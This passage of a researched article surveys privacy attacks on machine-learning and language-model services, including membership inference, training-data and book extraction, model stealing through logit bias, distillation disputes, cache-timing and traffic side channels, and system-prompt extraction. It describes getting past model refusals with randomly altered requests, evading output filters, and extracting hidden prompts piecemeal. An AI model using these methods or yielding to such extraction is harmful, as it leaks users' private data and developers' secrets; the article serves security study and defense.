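On a test in which half of the candidates are members, the attack in the right-hand column would be 60% accurate and the other only 55%. Yet the attacker can learn something from a flag that is right half the time, and practically nothing from one that is wrong 98.5% of the time. In general, if a fraction π of the candidates are members, the share of correct flags (the precision) is

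π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates.

Even LiRA looks weaker under conditions like these. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) gave the attacker 256 shadow models but removed several advantages that attackers had in earlier evaluations. The developer used standard techniques against overfitting, which is when a model fits its training examples too closely. The attacker had to set the threshold using the shadow models, because a real attacker doesn't have a list of the target's members to tune it on. At most 10% of the candidates were members. Precision often fell from near perfect to much lower levels.

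Repeating the training with different random seeds greatly changed which records were flagged at very low false-positive rates, but the ranking of records by likelihood ratio was more stable. These experiments used classifiers for images and shopping records, so the figures don't carry over directly to a chat assistant.

### How much confidence is "sufficient"?

Microsoft requires a "sufficient level of confidence or accuracy" but doesn't say how to measure it, so the choice of measure could decide whether an attack qualifies. If Microsoft looked at accuracy on a balanced test, the attack with 60% true positives would score higher than the one with 10%, although the former is nearly worthless in practice.

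Confidence, in the sense of the probability that a flagged record is a member, depends on what the attacker knew beforehand. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 100 for the attack with 10% true positives and 0.1% false positives. An attacker who starts with a 1% chance that the insurer trained on the letter ends at about 50%. If he knows that the patient filed an injury claim with this insurer, he might start at 50%, and the same flag would take him to 99%.

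To go from a 1% to a 95% probability that a record was in the training data, a researcher would need a likelihood ratio of about 1,900. If the attack detects 10% of the records that were in the training data, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.005%, or one false alarm in every 19,000 records that were not. This would be hard to prove, because the researcher would have to test many tens of thousands of known non-members just to see a few false alarms.

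The probability that a flag is correct seems the most useful measure for a security team because it describes what an attacker could do with the result. To use it, Microsoft would have to state both a threshold and a base rate. Its classification gives neither, so researchers have to choose their own assumptions and hope the engineers accept them.

A reconstruction can score nearly perfectly on word accuracy and still mislead the attacker. For example, a copy of the clinic's letter could have every word right except the patient's diagnosis.

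### Does membership inference work on large language models?

Researchers disagree about how well an attack can tell whether a given text was in a model's training data. The evidence that attacks do poorly comes from controlled tests, in which members (texts that were in the training data) and non-members are random samples of the same collection. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) cites several such tests in which attacks barely beat guessing. Other studies, which took their non-members from text that appeared after the model's training cutoff, had reported much better results, with an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An attack can do well in those studies by distinguishing old text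 from new, without detecting whether a text was used in training.

One objection to the controlled tests is that their attacks were weak. They used no reference models because pretraining even one large language model is so expensive, though earlier work on classifiers had shown that reference models help a great deal. On this view, nobody had yet tried a strong attack on a properly pretrained language model.

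Hayes and colleagues tested a stronger attack, LiRA with 128 reference models, on more than 4,000 models that they pretrained on public web text, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. It clearly beat chance, so the weakness of earlier attacks partly explained their poor results. But when the models were trained in the usual way, with a single pass over a standard amount of text for their size, the AUC peaked at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and was only 0.553 for the largest.

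The figures were higher when training departed from normal practice. Training a model with 44 million parameters twice on half the text, instead of once on all of it, raised its figure from 0.620 to 0.744. Another model, with 140 million parameters, reached 0.797 after ten passes.

An AUC is an average, so a few records might be very exposed even if most are safe. Hayes and colleagues also checked the 1,000 examples that the attack ranked as most likely to be members of one model's training data, and 713 of them were. But about half of all the candidates were members. If only 1% had been, and the error rates had stayed the same, about 2.4% of the examples it flagged would have been members. The sceptics therefore seem closer to the truth about pretraining text, at least for models of this size. Commercial models are far larger, and nobody outside the companies could afford to repeat the experiment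 on them.

Attackers do better when the target is fine-tuning data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that correctly identified 66.3% of the fine-tuning examples, at a 1% false positive rate, in a test on a version of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The previous best attack identified 17.5%. The new attack needs no shadow models because it uses the model from before fine-tuning as its reference. The paper concludes that audits with weaker attacks may badly underestimate how much a fine-tuned model leaks.

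*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 for its attack on six datasets, while methods without a reference model stayed near 0.6. With false positives limited to 0.1%, the attack found only 2.6% of the training examples in one dataset of educational text, but that was almost four times as many as the next best method found.

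If 1% of candidates were in the training data, about 40% of the flags from the attack on GPT-2 would be correct, as would about 21% of those from the window-based attack on the educational text. These attacks are far more informative than the ones on pretraining data, but on their own they don't prove that a given person's data was used.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measured different situations. Pretraining usually passes once over an enormous amount of text, so each document has little effect. A company that fine-tunes on its own letters has much less text and may go over it several times. Fine-tuning seems to expose its data more than ordinary pretraining does, but it is not the worst case. Jebreel and Sánchez found that image classifiers built on a pretrained model leaked less than those trained from scratch on the same small dataset.

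The clinic's letter was in the insurer's fine-tuning data, so it falls into the more exposed group. But the attacks described here require the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, as well as the original model or a good substitute. Someone who only has the insurer's chat window sees the finished text but not the probabilities. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on classifiers that need only the final answer, but those take a great many queries to reveal much, and a classifier's answer is far simpler than a paragraph of text.

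### Memorization and extraction

In extraction, the model itself produces the training text, so the attacker doesn't need a candidate record. Extraction is possible because models memorize some of their training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical results suggesting that a model must memorize some data to reach the best accuracy, because it has no other way to handle rare cases that resemble nothing else in the training set. Memorization increases with model size and with how often a text appears in the training data.

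*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two measures of memorization. A passage is discoverably memorized if the model continues it word for word when given the preceding text. Many language models do this for roughly 1% of their training data. A passage is extractably memorized if someone without access to the training data can write a prompt that produces it. The second measure is more relevant to a bounty, because an outsider attacking an insurer's model, for example, wouldn't have the first half of a clinic's letter from the training data.

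Extraction proves membership, since a model can't have memorized a text that it never trained on, but a text can be identified as a member without being practical to extract. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 members that their attack had correctly identified, giving the model the first 50 tokens of each. None had a meaningful probability of being extracted. Even the easiest to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. This result supports Microsoft's decision to treat membership inference and reconstruction as separate types. Google's bounty rules, by contrast, use "membership inference" to mean extraction.

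Some older attacks called reconstruction would probably not meet Microsoft's definition, which requires recovering individual records from the training data. In model inversion, which was on the 2019 list, an attacker recovers only a typical example of a class, such as an average-looking face for one person's label.

### How to tell a real record from an invented one

Language models readily generate plausible but fictitious letters, with names and diagnoses. If the insurer's assistant produces what looks like a clinic's letter, the attacker has to show that it is a copy of one in the training data.

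If an open model's training data is public, a researcher can search the data for the model's output. Nasr and colleagues did this for nine such models and counted an extraction only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched exactly. They chose this length by comparing the training data with news articles written after it was collected. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They also excluded trivial matches such as lists of numbers. By this standard, between 0.1% and about 1.4% of the tokens that the models generated were part of a memorized passage.

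OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so researchers combined four large public datasets into a 9-terabyte substitute and searched it for text that ChatGPT had produced. A long exact match with a web page is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The method misses any text that was in OpenAI's data but not in the substitute, so it gives a lower bound on how much of the output came from training data.

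Under Microsoft's rules, a researcher who confirms a reconstructed passage by finding it on the web also gives Microsoft a reason to grade it as public data, for which reconstruction is rated only Low. That grade is open to dispute for personal details that ended up online by accident, because they were not "designed for public consumption", in the words of Microsoft's definition. A private letter would get a much higher grade, but an outsider could confirm it only by recognizing it as his own or relying on the company to look it up.

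### ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr and colleagues first tried ordinary extraction methods on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Only 0.02% of its output matched the collection, so the model seemed far more private than any other they had tested. They then found that a certain repetitive request could make the model drop its conversational style and produce text like its pretraining data, which raised the rate of memorized output about 150-fold.

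"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" reports extracting more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages from ChatGPT for $200 in fees. The longest had more than 4,000 characters. Extrapolating from other models, the paper estimates that an attacker with more money could extract about a gigabyte. This estimate is loose because the experiment sampled a very small part of what the model could produce.

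In a check of 15,000 of the outputs, 16.9% contained memorized personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses. The information belonged to dozens of people. Among the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% had details that also appeared in the web collection. The details in the rest may have been invented, or real but missing from the collection.

The researchers discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, reported it to OpenAI on August 30, and waited 90 days before publishing. They said the method was specific to this model and did not work on the other commercial models they had tried, so it is now mainly of historical interest. But it showed that training a model to behave as an assistant can hide memorized text without removing it.

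### Whole books in 2025 and 2026

Later work has recovered much longer texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how much of various books Meta's Llama 3 models had memorized. For some books, it was ten times more than the researchers' earlier worst-case estimate. The researchers caution that most of their measurements tested many short excerpts separately, giving the model the real text before each one, and don't show that anyone could extract a whole book at once. These results led them to try reconstructing one book from a single short opening. According to a later paper on commercial models, they recovered almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

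*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is that later paper. In August and September 2025, the researchers gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked for the continuation, then kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, and the researchers got past the refusals by submitting many randomly altered versions of the request. The table shows each model's best single run on the Harry Potter book. The cost excludes the initial attempts to get past refusals.

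| Model | Refused at first | Share of the book recovered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter and may have memorized more than it produced.

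Because the companies' training data is secret, Ahmed and colleagues counted only long passages that matched the book almost exactly. A passage could contain small gaps but needed at least 100 matching words in total. The longest had 9,070 words. As a control, they tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. Every model failed at the first step, which makes it hard to attribute the other results to good guessing.

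The researchers told the four companies on September 9, 2025 and waited 90 days, after which the method still worked on some of the systems.

These results are strong evidence that commercial models can reproduce long texts from their training data, but a famous novel is close to the best case for an attacker, because copies and quotations of it are all over the web and he knows how it begins. The researchers chose most of the 13 books because Llama had memorized them well, yet most attempts recovered 10% or less. The clinic's letter may appear only once in the insurer's data, so it would probably be harder to extract.

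Requiring an exact match also misses some privacy leaks. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it kept the characters and events but used different words, and they rightly counted none of it as extraction. But if the insurer's assistant paraphrased the clinic's letter and got the diagnosis right, the patient would be no better off than if it had copied the letter exactly. Microsoft might then have to treat the flaw as attribute inference, which carries the same severity.

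### Defenses and their costs

The easiest defense is to remove duplicates from the training data, since models are much more likely to reproduce text they have trained on many times. In the insurer's files, an email thread might contain twenty copies of the clinic's letter because every reply quotes it. Searching for exact matches is practical even at a large scale. Nasr and colleagues needed three weeks on one large machine to index 9 terabytes and run all their searches.

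But deduplication does not eliminate memorization. Their tests included two sizes of the Pythia model, each in an ordinary version and a version trained on deduplicated data. At the larger size, 0.548% of the ordinary model's output was memorized text, compared with 0.596% of the deduplicated model's. At the smaller size, the deduplicated model also produced slightly more memorized text. One possible reason is that removing duplicate documents leaves many repeated passages inside otherwise different documents. The researchers also matched the output against web text, so their results don't show how well deduplication protects a letter that occurs only once.

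Output filters instead block memorized text before it reaches the user. Gemini's service sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to a page about reciting copyrighted material. Ahmed and colleagues avoided this by changing their settings, and with other models they avoided refusals by asking for shorter replies. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request but fulfilled the same request later. A filter leaves the text in the weights, so it gives no protection if someone finds a way around it or obtains the model. To block private letters, the insurer would also have to keep a searchable copy of them, or at least their fingerprints, next to the public service. A strict filter will also sometimes block a legitimate quotation.

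Differential privacy is the only one of these defenses with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. For a privacy parameter ε, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. The usual method for neural networks limits the size of each example's contribution to a weight update and then adds random noise.

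The limit applies directly to membership inference, because an attacker's true-positive rate can then be at most e^ε times his false-positive rate. With ε = 1, an attacker who accepts 0.1% false positives can find at most 0.27% of the members. If 1% of the candidates are members, no more than 2.7% of his flags will be right. The attack with 10% true positives and 0.1% false positives would be impossible for any ε below about 4.6. (A common variant adds a second parameter, δ, which allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails.)

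Differential privacy also limits the reconstruction of individual records. It gives no guarantee against property inference, because a property of the whole dataset, such as the share of claimants with epilepsy, hardly depends on any one letter. It isn't meant to protect the model's weights either.

Differential privacy makes models less accurate and training slower. Jebreel and Sánchez consider ε ≤ 1 a meaningful level of privacy and say that the loss of accuracy has limited the method's use. In practice, organizations often choose much larger values. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 statistics, according to Vassilev and colleagues. At that value, e^ε is more than 300 million, so the formal limit rules out almost nothing. The actual protection may be much better than the worst case, but it is hard to say by how much.

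They therefore recommend that developers also measure leakage directly. The insurer could add some invented letters to its training data and then check whether the finished model reveals them. As with the control models used to detect poisoning, only the developer can run this test.

A less demanding option, though one without a guarantee, is to reduce overfitting. Jebreel and Sánchez found that ordinary techniques for doing this greatly weakened LiRA without making the model less accurate, and that starting from a pretrained model helped further. Developers have good reasons to do both anyway. Jebreel and Sánchez also found that the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data was closely related to the attack's success, so developers can use it as a rough warning sign without running an attack.

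Deduplication is still useful when a developer uses differential privacy, because the privacy guarantee covers one record at a time. If twenty emails quote the clinic's letter and each counts as a separate record, training with ε = 1 gives the letter only the guarantee of ε = 20.

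## What can be inferred about the model itself and about other users' inputs?

The insurer's model is worth protecting too, because a rival could copy it for much less than the developer spent on training it. Microsoft calls this model theft (formerly model stealing), which means inferring a model's architecture or weights, or copying its function, from its responses. In the November 2024 copy of its classification, Microsoft rates the flaw Critical if the model's details are confidential, Important if they are general business data, and Low if they are public. It rates inferences about training data Important at most, so copying the insurer's model could receive a higher severity rating than reconstructing the clinic's letter.

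### Exact weights, architecture and working copies

An attacker with the exact weights can run the model on his own machines, without the operator's filters or paying for each answer. If he learns only the architecture, such as the width of the layers, he still has to train a model himself, but he has a better idea of how large it needs to be. He can also train a model to imitate a large number of the original's answers, without knowing its weights or architecture. The imitation will have different weights and perhaps a different architecture, but it may do the same job.

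*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two standards for a copy. An accurate copy performs as well as the original on some kind of task, while a high-fidelity copy gives nearly the same output for every input. For example, if a rival's model grades car damage as well as an insurer's but makes its mistakes on different photographs, it is accurate but not high-fidelity. Microsoft's example of model theft is a "functionally equivalent copy", which sounds like the stricter, high-fidelity standard.

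Researchers have recovered some small neural networks almost exactly by making tiny changes to the input and measuring how the output changes. These methods don't work on commercial language models. Language models take whole tokens as input, so an attacker can't make tiny changes. They also contain components the methods can't handle, their outputs have limited precision, and they are at least thousands of times larger. Carlini and colleagues therefore tried to recover only the last layer.

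### How output scores reveal the last layer

Just before a language model chooses the next token, it has reduced everything it has read to a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × hidden vector.

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden vector. In the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, 8,192 hidden numbers determine 32,000 scores, so the scores can't all vary independently.

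A toy model shows what an attacker can learn from this. It has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. For three prompts, the hidden vectors are (3, 1), (1, 2) and (5, 0), which give these scores:

| Token | Weights in the last layer | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| deny | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| refer | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
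| wait | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The attacker sees only the scores. He notices that the third column is twice the first minus the second, and that every further prompt also gives a combination of the first two columns. Only two columns are independent, so the hidden vector must have two numbers.

The attacker can also use the first two columns as a substitute for the last layer, with weights of (3, 1) for "approve", (1, 2) for "deny", (4, 3) for "refer" and (5, 0) for "wait". With these weights, a hidden vector of (2, −1) gives the scores for the third prompt. The substitute equals the true matrix W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix, so he has the last layer "up to a linear transformation". He can't determine this two-by-two matrix from the scores, because a model with the substitute weights and correspondingly altered hidden vectors would produce the same scores.

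With a real model, rounding errors make every column slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the singular values of the table of scores, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction. The values drop sharply once only rounding error is left. The method found the hidden dimension of five of six open models to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

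Commercial services don't show customers all the scores. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could give four tokens a large bias B, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was already the likeliest. A log-probability is the token's score minus a quantity that is the same for every token in that response, so this quantity cancels when he subtracts one log-probability from another:

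zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B,

where z is the original score, y is the log-probability returned, i is one of the four boosted tokens and R is the likeliest token. He then does the same with four more tokens, and so on. To find only the hidden dimension, he needs scores for slightly more tokens than there are dimensions, which is much cheaper than collecting scores for the whole vocabulary.

### Results on OpenAI's models

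With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried the attack on five models that were available on January 1, 2024.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

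OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. For ada and babbage, the recovered layer was nearly identical to the real one, after allowing for the unknown linear transformation. To protect the weights, the researchers did not extract the layer from the other three models. They also deleted the data they had.

This is the most precise result on model theft from a commercial language model, but it covers a small part of the model. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the last layer would contain about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for this layer. The hidden dimension may be more informative, since it often indicates a model's overall size. Read literally, Microsoft's definition covers the dimension, because it is part of the architecture and the definition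 sets no minimum for how much an attacker has to recover, while Google's bounty rules require exact weights.

After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities alone isn't enough. An attacker who can still set a logit bias can raise a token's score until the model outputs that token, then calculate the original score from the bias required. This took about 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for the main attack. Other proposed defenses were adding noise to the scores or replacing the logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens.

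Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer, because the earlier layers aren't linear. No one appears to have published a case of recovering a second layer from a commercial model. The public disputes since then have been about copying a model's abilities.

### The distillation disputes

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do it too, by sending a stronger model many questions and fine-tuning his own model on the answers. He can also have the stronger model grade his model's answers and use the grades for reinforcement learning.

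OpenAI began privately raising concerns about this after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. In a memo to a US House committee on February 12, 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had detected new ways of getting around its defenses.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which would be useful for training a model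 to reason.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It matched some of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. These records would be good evidence of who asked the questions, but Anthropic described them without publishing them, so outsiders can't check. The records also wouldn't show how much the answers improved the rival models. Measuring that would require training the same model without the answers, which only the accused companies could do.

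In April, Mahmood told the House committee that Google and xAI had made similar accusations. When US officials accused Moonshot in July of stealing intellectual property for its Kimi K3 model, several researchers replied that evidence of distillation was lacking, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their development. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and another model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first came out, so the list can't be right for the original R1, though it may include models used for later updates.

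China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that US companies also use. This doesn't really answer Anthropic, which also calls distillation legitimate in general but objects to the fraudulent accounts and to competitors' use of its outputs.

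OpenAI then directly accused Moonshot of distillation on September 30, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, which had denied building its models through distillation. The article also covers a newer claim that both Moonshot and DeepSeek trained on answers from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. That claim rests mainly on anonymous sources, and nobody has published technical evidence for it.

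### Is distillation a security flaw?

Distillation mostly looks like a breach of terms. The developer would willingly sell each answer a distiller collects to an ordinary customer, so no single exchange reveals anything it meant to hide. Anthropic complains that the companies broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. A breach of contract is easier to allege than theft, but it may not be easy to take to court. In Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), a Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance says that American companies lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

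The remedies also differ from those for an ordinary flaw, because a company can't patch a model so that its answers are useful to customers but useless for training. Anthropic has responded by looking for suspicious patterns across accounts, checking some customers' identities more carefully, and trying to make its outputs less useful to distillers. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, although this would also harm any honest customer suspected by mistake.

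Microsoft's description of model theft offers the best argument for calling distillation a flaw, because it covers an attacker who uses a model's answers to make a functionally equivalent copy. But rivals have been accused of distilling particular abilities, such as coding and reasoning, which a model can gain without matching the original on every input. A bounty hunter would also find it hard to prove equivalence, and would probably have to break the provider's terms to try.

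The case is stronger when the attacker gets something that the company withholds from all its customers. Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and the companies hide or encrypt it. The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes how researchers could recover encrypted reasoning by replaying it to a weaker model that lacked the newer protections. They bypassed a protection the company had put in place, so the company can fix it in the usual way. It is still unclear whether this counts as model theft, because the reasoning is neither the architecture nor the weights.

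### Another user's text in the model's answers

Suppose a patient tells an insurer's AI assistant that she had a seizure while driving, and another customer tries to find out what she wrote. Microsoft calls this input extraction and gives the example of a specially worded request that makes the model reveal part of another user's input. The November 2024 copy of its classification rates input extraction Important for confidential or highly confidential inputs and Low for the rest.

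Inference doesn't change the model's weights, so the patient's message can reach the other customer in only two ways. If the insurer later trained the model on her conversation, recovering her message is training data reconstruction. Otherwise, the software must have put her message into an input that the other customer can influence.

This might be deliberate. For example, an assistant for a group chat has to read everyone's messages, and a participant might get it to repeat one that he isn't allowed to see. It might also be a mistake, such as a bug that loads the wrong customer's history. In both cases the attacker gets the text through the model's answer, which fits Microsoft's rule that he must infer it "using the model itself". But if the bug shows him her history on the page without any help from the model, it is ordinary information disclosure. (An instruction hidden in a document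 that makes the assistant send her text elsewhere is prompt injection.)

In the measured attacks on users' inputs, by contrast, the attacker draws inferences from how quickly the service responds or from the size of the data it sends, without reading the text of the answer.

### Shared caches

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can write the first token of its answer. To save work, many services store the results for a while. If a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the service can reuse the stored results for those tokens, and the answer starts sooner. If the service shares this cache among customers, an answer that starts quickly suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

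Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. A "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, so that nobody else could have already put it in the cache. An "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers timed the reply. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for completely new prompts. They counted a difference as caching only if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests, and they used a stricter limit when they ran several tests on one service.

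Eight of the providers cached prompts, and seven of these shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model. Distinguishing cached from uncached prompts by response time had an average precision of mostly around 0.8, where average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall (the true-positive rate). An attacker willing to miss some cached prompts could be almost always right about the ones they identified.

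But half of the timings in the audit came from attempts to hit the cache. A real attacker would mostly guess prompts that nobody had sent, so his precision would be lower. He would also have to know exactly how the prompt began, including any system prompt that the insurer's software put before the customer's message. When the prompts or their matching beginnings were short, the attack's accuracy fell to chance.

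Gu and colleagues considered whether an attacker could recover an unknown prompt by guessing one token at a time, but they couldn't make this work. They couldn't reliably detect a match that was one token longer, and a single wrong guess ruins all the later ones. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first attempt may put their own guess in the cache. They thought the attack might be easier when most of the prompt follows a known template.

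The attack they demonstrated is closer to membership inference than to extraction, since the attacker confirms a text he already has. Under Microsoft's definition of input extraction, the attacker must "extract or reconstruct" the input, so a cache hit alone might not qualify. The attack does seem to meet the requirement of "using the model itself", because the attacker sends ordinary requests through the legitimate interface, even though he learns from the delay rather than the answer.

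The same measurements showed that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns text into lists of numbers for searching, reused the results for the shared beginning of different inputs. A service can do this only if the model processes each token without looking at later ones. If the model is a transformer (the standard design for language models), it must therefore be decoder-only, an architectural detail that OpenAI had not disclosed.

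At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported the problem, and OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache between organizations. Giving each user a separate cache prevents leaks between users and keeps most of the speedup, because different people rarely send long prompts with the same beginning. Separate caches don't hide the model's architecture, because an attacker can still time their own repeated prompts.

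### Whisper Leak

An eavesdropper can learn something about a conversation without access to the model. Chat services usually send an answer a few tokens at a time, in encrypted packets. Encryption hides the words but not their length, because an encrypted packet is longer than its contents by a fixed amount. Anyone who can watch the traffic, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, sees a sequence of packet sizes and delays that depends on the answer.

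In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the sequence of packet sizes and delays reveals the topic of a conversation. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognize the money-laundering conversations from the packet data, and tested them on 20 versions of the question that were not in the training set.

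Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and around 50% for guessing in this test. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored at least 97%. The lowest best score was 71.2%, for an Amazon model. The best scores for Google's models were between 81.9% and 84.0%, perhaps because Google sends many tokens together.

McDonald and Bar Or's main result is for a more realistic case, in which only one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic. For 17 of the models, they project that an eavesdropper could catch 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms, and for eight of these, 50%. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's account of the research, describes this as a practical threat.

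These projections are much less certain than "100% precision" suggests. For several models, the projected precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. One false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated conversations would have exactly this effect, since

0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,300) ≈ 10%.

So 100% seems to mean that the classifier made no mistakes in a test of roughly this size, which is too small to measure how often it would be wrong when 9,999 out of 10,000 conversations are innocent. McDonald and Bar Or warn that the figures are extrapolations. The task may also have been easier than a real one, because random Quora questions differ from questions about money laundering in many ways. Telling money laundering from tax evasion would be harder. But the classifier they tested with more data improved, and an eavesdropper could combine several conversations by the same person.

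Other attacks on encrypted traffic try to recover more than the topic. McDonald and Bar Or cite Weiss and others (2024), who worked out the length of each token from packet sizes and used a language model to guess sentences that fitted those lengths. Schneier, in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, quotes a study of speculative decoding, in which the service guesses several tokens ahead to save time and the number of correct guesses affects the traffic. When the model's answers had little randomness, an eavesdropper could identify the user's prompt from a set of 50 known prompts more than 75% of the time. With more randomness, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%, depending on the version of the technique, compared with 2% for random guessing.

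Services can hide the pattern by adding random text to each packet, sending tokens in groups, or inserting fake packets. None removed the leak completely. Random text lowered the score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. That drop matters when the topic is rare, because even a few more false alarms then make the attack much less useful. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced protections between August and October 2025, after the experiments. Some other providers declined or never replied.

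Whisper Leak probably doesn't qualify as inferential disclosure under Microsoft's rule. The eavesdropper may use the model to collect examples for his classifier, but he gets the victim's information from the network and never sends a request about it. He also learns the topic of the input, not its text. Microsoft rated the risk as moderate, which isn't a level in the input extraction row of the November 2024 copy. This suggests its engineers used a different row, though they may have adjusted the rating because the attack is hard to carry out.

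### System prompts

The insurer's system prompt is also part of the model's input, but it belongs to the operator, not another user. An attacker usually tries to extract it by asking. The model processes the system prompt and the customer's message as one piece of text, and it can repeat, summarize or translate any part of it. If the insurer has instructed the model to keep the prompt secret, the attacker can ask indirectly or for a little at a time. An attacker may also infer a rule from the assistant's behavior, for example by noticing that it never promises a payment.

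A model asked for its instructions can easily invent some. Every insurer's assistant is presumably told to be polite and to discuss only insurance, so a plausible list of such rules proves nothing. The attacker can ask in different ways across several new conversations and check whether the wording stays the same. If a long passage recurs word for word, that is fairly good evidence of copying, particularly if it contains odd details such as an internal form number. It isn't conclusive, because a model can repeat the same invention, or a prompt it saw during training.

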